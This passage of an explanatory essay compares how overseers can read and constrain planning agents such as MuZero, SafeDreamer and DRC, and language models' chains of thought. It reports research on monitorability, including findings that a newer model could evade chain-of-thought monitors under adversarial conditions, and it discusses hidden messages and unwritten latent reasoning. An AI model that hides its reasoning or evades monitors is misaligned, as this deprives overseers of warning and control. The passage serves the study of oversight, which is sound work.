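Researchers have built such detectors into tree searches. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) trains a safety critic, a network that predicts future costs, before the agent is deployed. During the search, the critic cuts off lines it predicts are unsafe. Earlier methods estimated costs by sampling during the search, and the estimates varied so much that the planner had to stay far from the cost limit. Parthasarathy and colleagues report higher rewards within the same limits, and fewer violations when the planner's model differs from the real environment.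 *ConstrainedZero* (2024) instead adds an estimate of the probability of failure to the outputs of the agent's network, and the search chooses actions to meet a target level of safety.

Search can make a detector's small errors much more serious. Suppose a planner compares 500 plans, 100 of which cross a dangerous area, and the detector misses 2% of the dangerous ones, so two of them pass the test. If the dangerous area is also the quickest route, those two plans have the highest predicted rewards, and the planner picks one of them even though the detector caught the other 98. *ConstrainedZero* addresses overfitting to failure predictions by adjusting the target safety level during planning with a statistical method called adaptive conformal inference.

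### Limits on cost

A strict ban is often impractical, because almost every plan carries some risk. The usual alternative is to score harmful events and limit the total score. *Threshold UCT* (2024), which introduces a tree search that does this, argues that an explicit limit controls safety better than an improvised penalty in the reward. The delivery robot example illustrates the difference, with a penalty of 15 times the chance of a collision.

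| Plan | Reward | Chance of a collision | Reward minus penalty | The same with all rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a crowd | 10 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| Past one person | 8 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 14.5 |
| Long way round | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

With the penalty, the robot passes one person. If the owner doubles the value of deliveries, it goes through the crowd instead. With a limit of 0.1 on the chance of a collision, it passes one person at either delivery value. An overseer can also understand and discuss a limit of 0.1 more easily than a penalty weight of 15.

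The search has to take the limit into account while it builds the tree. *Threshold UCT* criticises an earlier method that ignores costs during the search and applies the limit only when it picks the final action. Such a search may use most of its simulations on plans that the limit rules out, leaving little information about the plans that remain. Threshold UCT considers the trade-off between reward and cost both during the search and in the final choice. To do the same, MuZero would have to store a predicted cost as well as a value on each branch, and an overseer could then read that cost too.

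### Costs in a latent model

A detector can only work if the latent state contains what it has to detect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind et al., 2022) addresses this by training the model to predict the next cost as well as the next observation and reward. If passing close to a person has a cost, the delivery robot's network can no longer merge its two corridors without increasing the loss. This protects only what someone assigned a cost before training. The agent in the paper then learns a policy that keeps costs down, and it does not search when it acts.

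Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added predicted costs to planning in Dreamer's latent model. Two of their three versions plan at every decision. The planner samples 500 action sequences, each 15 steps long, and predicts the rewards and costs of each one in latent states. It then estimates the cost of a whole episode by scaling up the average cost per step:

estimated cost = (predicted cost over 15 steps / 15) × length of the episode

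If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, one predicted collision with a cost of 1 gives a sequence an estimated cost of about 67. This exceeds the limit of 2, so the planner rejects the sequence. It keeps the highest-reward sequences among those that pass, samples new ones around them, and repeats this for six rounds.

If too few sequences meet the cost limit, the planner continues with those that have the lowest cost, so the robot may still carry out a plan that breaks the limit. Huang and colleagues set the limit above zero in the tasks with camera images because the learned cost is slightly above zero even in safe situations. With a limit of zero, the planner might have rejected every sequence.

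This estimate leaves out collisions more than 15 steps away, so one of the two planning versions also subtracts a learned long-term penalty from the reward when it ranks the safe sequences. The third version, like Dreamer, uses the model only to train a policy and doesn't plan when it acts.

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer mainly on simulated robots that have to reach places, push boxes or press buttons without touching obstacles. In their best-known result, the version of SafeDreamer that doesn't plan when it acts earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent with a learned model, with a 94.3% lower safety cost. In a car-racing game where every step with a skidding wheel adds 1 to the cost, the same version scored 763 with an average cost of 0.04, while DreamerV3, which ignores costs, scored 775 with a cost of 580. On a racetrack with barriers, this version of SafeDreamer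 reduced the cost from 56 to 0.4, but the reward also fell, from 32 to 25.

These results show that predicted costs in a latent model can make an agent much safer, but most of the benefit doesn't require a search that an overseer could read. In a task with moving obstacles, one of the two versions that planned at every decision earned more reward than the trained policy. In a pushing task, the trained policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push the box quickly, but both planning versions had difficulty finding this trick.

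An exact model didn't solve the problem either. Huang and colleagues ran a similar planner in the real simulator, with no learned estimate of costs beyond the 15 steps, and it had trouble staying safe among dense or moving obstacles. The short horizon may not be the only reason for this, because the simulator is slow and the planner could compare only 150 sequences at a time.

When Huang and colleagues removed the loss for reconstructing the camera image in one task but kept the loss for predicting costs, the agent's costs did not fall. They suggest that a model that reconstructs observations more precisely also predicts costs more accurately. Another possible reason is that costs are rare in the training data, which gives the network little to learn from. In a related test, giving unsafe moments more weight in the cost loss seemed to help. At least in this task, a detector trained on labelled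 accidents worked much better when the latent state also had to describe the rest of the scene.

In the tasks without images, the planner calculated costs from the decoded observation instead of using the learned cost, and Huang and colleagues could set the limit to zero. This is close to the chess programmer's test on a board position because it checks a state that a person can read, but the check is only as reliable as the decoded prediction.

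The cost limit is also easier to adjust than MuZero's goal, which is stored in learned values that can't be replaced without retraining. The planner estimates cost using only its predictions for the next 15 steps, then compares the estimate with a number in the code, which an overseer could lower between two decisions. Huang and colleagues tested different limits only on the version without planning, and they trained it separately for each limit, so the effect of changing the limit after training is unknown.

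### Limiting the search

An overseer can limit the number of simulations exactly, because the code counts them and stops at the limit regardless of what the network has learned. MuZero can also stop early and choose its move from the visit counts so far. Gumbel MuZero is less flexible because it divides a fixed number of simulations into rounds in advance.

Limiting the search restricts only the computation spent on each decision, and the policy prior stays as strong as training made it. An overseer who reduces the search to make the agent less capable would therefore weaken it in Go but have little effect in most Atari games, where the prior plays well on its own.

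Removing search from training has a larger effect. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network of the same size on *Ms. Pac-Man* with Q-learning, a standard method that needs no search. That network learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. A developer who wants a weaker agent therefore has to act before the search results become part of the prior.

Limiting the search can also undo the other oversight benefits. With one simulation, an overseer has no line of play from which to forecast the next five moves, and a detector inside the tree has no future states to check. A ban at the root still works, but otherwise the prior determines the action. If the prior learned without penalties, it may favor an action that a longer search would have rejected. When time runs out, it would be safer for the code to use a default action that people picked in advance, such as stopping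 the robot.

### Transparent agents from opaque parts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on giving AI systems safe motivations, distinguishes several ways to make AI systems less opaque. One is to build a more transparent agent out of parts that stay opaque, which he calls *open agency*, after Eric Drexler. Another is interpretability, which tries to make the parts themselves readable. A third is to replace machine learning with a new and more transparent kind of AI, such as one that people program directly.

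Carlsmith compares open agency to a corporation. Nobody can read the employees' brains, but a corporation is easier to understand than a single brain if its memos truthfully record the plans and the reasons behind them. The main current example of open agency is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

MuZero is partly an open agency, because its search is written in code and its learned functions do separate jobs. But the functions communicate mainly through latent states. If their messages were memos, as in Carlsmith's comparison, each would have a readable heading with an action, a reward and a value, followed by thousands of unexplained numbers. Carlsmith expects that a shared, opaque memory could make a system faster or cheaper to build but less transparent.

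MuZero's latent memory lasts for only one search. Carlsmith worries about a system like a single clever employee who documents each task but remembers everything privately, and who could keep a hidden plan from one task to the next. MuZero discards its tree after every decision and encodes the recent observations again, so no latent state carries over. SafeDreamer's model, by contrast, carries a recurrent state from step to step.

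MuZero's code calculates the move from the search's counts and values, so the readable record drives the behaviour. Carlsmith notes that the written reasoning of language models is often unfaithful, meaning that it does not drive the behaviour, and suggests changing the text to see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. MuZero passes this test, because raising the stored value of a branch during the search makes the selection rule favour that branch by an amount that anyone can work out.

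A decoded picture would fail the same test, because the dynamics function reads only the latent state, so editing the picture changes nothing. A developer could make the picture matter by decoding every predicted state and encoding the result again before the next step, much as Carlsmith suggests paraphrasing a model's written reasoning to remove hidden messages. Re-encoding would take more computation, lose anything a single picture can't show, such as speed, and still allow faint patterns in the pixels to carry information.

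Carlsmith also questions whether open agency can compete, because he expects that requiring readable reasoning will eventually make systems slower or more expensive to build. Chung and colleagues found no such penalty in Sokoban, and in the SafeDreamer task the loss that made states readable also made the agent safer. Both are small visual worlds in which a picture shows nearly everything that matters. There is no obvious equivalent of a picture for a system that plans a business deal or a scientific project.

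Readable states also don't explain why the network rates one position higher than another, and the same is true in AlphaZero. Someone would have to interpret the value network itself to find out.

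## How this compares with networks that plan without a written search

When a program has no search in its code, an overseer who wants to read its plan has to interpret the network itself. Some of the most detailed work of this kind studies two networks, one that plays Sokoban and one that plays chess. In both, researchers found something like a plan in the activations, altered it, and checked whether the network chose a different move.

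### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

The Sokoban network is DRC, one of the agents in Chung and colleagues' prediction experiments. It has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and learned to play by trial and error. It plays Sokoban at least as well as MuZero, although it has neither a written search nor a separate dynamics function. DRC's hidden activations helped moderately in predicting its moves, but Chung and colleagues couldn't tell whether the activations contained a plan or were just easier to learn from than the level itself.

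Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

The first probes made two predictions for every square of the level: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, yet it did far better than a probe that saw the board instead. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap.

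When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded routes also became better predictions of what it later did. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some levels the agent replaced a route that wouldn't work with a longer one. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence that it forms them, because it comes mainly from such examples.

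To test whether the agent acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. A linear probe has one vector for each possible answer, and adding one of these vectors to the activations at a square pushes the network towards its answer. They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

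| Route edited | Layer | Success with the probe's vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 1 | 95% | 34% |
| | 2 | 90% | 30% |
| | 3 | 99% | 28% |
| A box's | 1 | 56% | 32% |
| | 2 | 73% | 31% |
| | 3 | 81% | 4% |

The probe's vectors did better than the random vectors in every row. Results with the random vectors varied widely from one set to the next. The random vectors may sometimes have worked because any large disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it.

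Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan in a DRC network without a probe. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of these, which they call path channels, a high number means that the agent or a box will move from that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

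Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to change the action the agent was about to take. Edits to the box channels worked 86% of the time, compared with 83% for edits based on an earlier probe. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53% and 21%. They explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. A probe can therefore predict well while relying partly on channels the network doesn't use.

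Because the plan has a simple format, Taufeeque and colleagues could trace how the network's weights build it. Some weights extend a route by one square in the same direction, and weaker ones let it turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes remain, the channels for their directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, an agent that had trained only on 10 × 10 levels solved a 40 × 40 level. They found the same main mechanisms in four other trained networks.

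Taufeeque and colleagues regard DRC as a mesa-optimiser, a network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, and its objective differs slightly from the one used in training. The training reward deducts 0.1 for every step, but the numbers along a route don't get weaker as the route gets longer. The agent prefers short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The difference is harmless here, but it would be hard to notice in ordinary play. They conclude that DRC has a learned value function as well as an internal planning process. The value function is more debatable, because they identify it by the path channels' similarities to an ordinary value function but also describe important differences.

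### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an AlphaZero-style chess engine that combines a neural network with MCTS. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy network without the search. With a single pass per move, the network plays at a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. Like MuZero's policy prior, it was trained on the outcomes of tree searches.

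Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. For each one they made a second board with a small change, such as an extra piece, that altered the network's preferred move. They ran the network on both boards, then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the changed board into the run on the original. If this made the network less likely to find the right move, the activations they replaced had held information the network needed.

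One important square was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Copying its activations in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Among most other squares, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that passes information from the landing square of the later move to that of the first move. They set one of its roughly 1.5 million such numbers to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the damage was at least as large as lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 18%. A probe could read the player's next move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

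Jenner and colleagues selected these puzzles because they require looking ahead, and didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies greatly with the position.

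The network sometimes computes the correct move but plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded the top-ranked move from every layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output was a different move. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead was working much as usual.

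In 87% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers push the network towards safe play, which is sensible in most games. They shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 72% of these puzzles. On a broader set of puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved.

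An overseer who found the winning line in the middle layers and used it to predict the network's move would have been wrong on all 8,648 puzzles. MuZero's plan can't fail this way, because the code takes the move from the visit counts and no later layer can replace it. The same preference for safety could still affect a tree search through the policy prior. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela with its search, it found these moves given enough simulations, but it needed more simulations with the final layer's policy than with the previous layer's.

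### Whether there is stronger causal evidence for these networks

The causal evidence for MuZero's plan, viewed as a list of moves, is stronger than for either network, and it requires no experiment because the selection rule is in the code. The DRC studies had to locate the plan before they could show that it affected behavior, and 21 of the 96 channels still have no label.

The evidence about what happens inside the network is stronger for DRC and Leela than for MuZero. Researchers have changed particular facts represented in DRC's and Leela's activations and seen behaviour change as predicted, but apparently nobody has yet done this with MuZero's latent states. We therefore don't know whether MuZero's policy network itself looks ahead. It may well do so in board games, since it learns from the same kind of target as Leela's. If it does, an overseer who limited MuZero to a single simulation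 would remove the readable planning but leave some unreadable planning inside the network.

The methods used on DRC and Leela might transfer to MuZero. They worked partly because both networks store separate activations for each square, so researchers knew where to look. MuZero's latent state in chess also has one set of numbers per square. But the linear probes that succeeded with DRC could miss information in MuZero. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that linear probes decoded scrambled CartPole states poorly, while probes with two hidden layers still decoded them perfectly.

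### One language model with and without a written search

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tested both kinds of planning in one type of network, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that learned only from text about four board games, including chess. Given a position and a move, the model writes out the next position. It can also list the legal moves with a value for each and pick the best one.

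In *external* search, ordinary code runs MCTS and calls the language model wherever AlphaZero would use the rules of the game. Like MuZero, this program runs a written search over learned transitions, but each node stores the board as text. An overseer can read each predicted position, and a programmer can write a test for whether White still has a queen.

The model also predicted almost every next position correctly on ordinary puzzles, and 99.6% of them on randomly generated boards that would never occur in normal play. If errors at that rate were independent, all ten positions in a ten-move line would be correct about 96% of the time. The code discards output in the wrong format, but it accepts a properly written board with a piece on the wrong square. A person could catch that error with a rule checker, but couldn't see a similar one in a MuZero node without a decoder.

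A model can therefore learn the transitions and still have readable states. Schultz and colleagues could do this because people already know how to write down a chess position and existing game engines could evaluate large numbers of training positions. MuZero needs neither a format for the state nor an engine to learn from.

In *internal* search, the model writes out the search itself, with no outside code running it. Schultz and colleagues trained the model to do this on search trees written as text. It lists candidate moves, writes the position after each, evaluates the replies and then names its choice. In one example, it first rates a move to d6 highest, but after writing out its three best moves and looking one step further, it switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move. On 5,980 positions, it wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time.

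External and internal search both improved play. The model's estimated chess rating was 2,923 without search, 2,988 with 100 external simulations and 3,209 with 2,000. Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings with external search aren't accurate, because they are for fast games, which the program is too slow to play. Play with internal search also improved as the model wrote larger trees.

External and internal search may leave similar records, but they choose the move differently. In external search, code calculates it from the numbers in the tree. In internal search, the model reads its own text and produces a move, which may not be the one its written values favour. An overseer could recompute the best move from the text and check that it matches the model's move, but a match wouldn't prove that the text produced the choice. The network might have chosen the move first and then written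 values that fit. A better test would be to edit one of the values and let the model finish the text, much as Carlsmith suggests for written reasoning.

### What written reasoning shows an overseer

General-purpose language models usually reason in ordinary sentences, known as a chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out that this gives overseers an unusual opportunity to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also call such monitoring imperfect and possibly fragile.

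A MuZero tree contains no written explanation of its plan. It can show that the delivery robot prefers the right-hand corridor, with a value of 9.97, but not what that number stands for. A language model planning the same delivery might write that the right-hand corridor is shorter and that somebody is standing in it. The text can name things that nobody thought to train a probe for, and another language model can read it much faster than a person could. It may also include considerations that never lead to an action, such as a shortcut the model rejected.

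A language model's written reasoning may still leave out much of what determines its answer. The model computes each token by passing activations through a fixed number of layers, and it can do a lot of reasoning in those layers without writing it down. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out has to pass through written tokens, so the text tends to matter more on hard problems. On easier ones, the model may have computed the answer before it starts to write an explanation. Training can also reward an answer without checking whether the model based it on the written reasoning.

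In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading reasoning models were poor at controlling what their chains of thought contained, which makes it harder for them to hide something from a reader.

The outlook for monitoring chains of thought had worsened by September, when OpenAI published a safety overview of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of previous models, according to the model card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack. OpenAI says in the overview that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall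 than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions, but overseers may get less warning when it does.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything and how far they can control what they write. Better basic language prediction and some changes to architecture improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over what they write. OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

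The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. This training improved monitorability in each of three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them because of training against a monitor. In models without such damage, it helped monitors predict unsafe answers. The reward makes the text a better guide to the model's output, which is what a monitor needs most, but text can predict an answer well without describing how the network reached it.

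### Reasoning in latent vectors

A language model can also do more of its reasoning without words. A looped Transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so a network with 100 layers that loops four times does 400 layers' worth of computation per token. Longer calculations can then happen without being written out, so there is less reason to expect the text to contain them.

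Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped Transformers in Astra. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

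Looping a Transformer resembles MuZero's unrolling, since both feed vectors back into the same network. But each step of MuZero's unrolling represents one imagined action, chosen by the search code, and comes with a predicted reward and value. An overseer can therefore tell that a vector represents the situation after "left, left, forward" and see its predicted value. A pass through a looped Transformer has no such label. It might correspond to a step in a plan, part of an addition or several unrelated things at once. The difference is smaller if MuZero also stores unfinished analysis in its latent states, as its designers suspect.

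DRC is closer to a looped language model than MuZero is, because it runs the same layers three times per move and no code chooses actions for it to imagine. Bush and Taufeeque's results show that people can sometimes read such reasoning, and even redirect it. This was easier because the network was small and every part of a plan in the game belongs to a square on a grid. A language model's plan for a business negotiation, for example, has no known layout of that kind.

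### Whether MuZero is really in between

People have written down more of how MuZero works than of how a language model works, but less than of how a chess engine works. This is only one of the things that matter to an overseer.

| System | Who runs the search | How the record represents situations | What connects the record to the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Written code | Board positions | Written code |
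| Schultz and colleagues' external search | Written code | Predicted boards in text | Written code |
| MuZero | Written code | Latent states | Written code |
| Schultz and colleagues' internal search | The network | Predicted boards in text | The network |
| Language model reasoning in words | The network | Sentences | The network |
| DRC | The network | Activations | The network |

MuZero resembles a chess engine in what runs the search and in what connects the search record to the move. It represents situations more like DRC, which is at the opposite end of the comparison, and it is harder to read than a language model that reasons in words. Schultz and colleagues' external search comes closest to being intermediate in every respect, since it learns the rules but keeps the board readable.

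Whether MuZero or a language model is easier to oversee therefore depends on what the overseer wants to know. An overseer can find out exactly how many alternatives MuZero compared and which it rated second best, whereas a chain of thought is an unreliable source for both. But a chain of thought may state in plain text whether a plan would bring a robot close to a person. Learning this from MuZero would require a decoder or a probe, and the latent state would have to have kept the information.

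The comparison could also change if language models do more of their reasoning in looped activations. That reasoning would have no readable sentences, like MuZero's, and would still lack MuZero's named actions and stored values.
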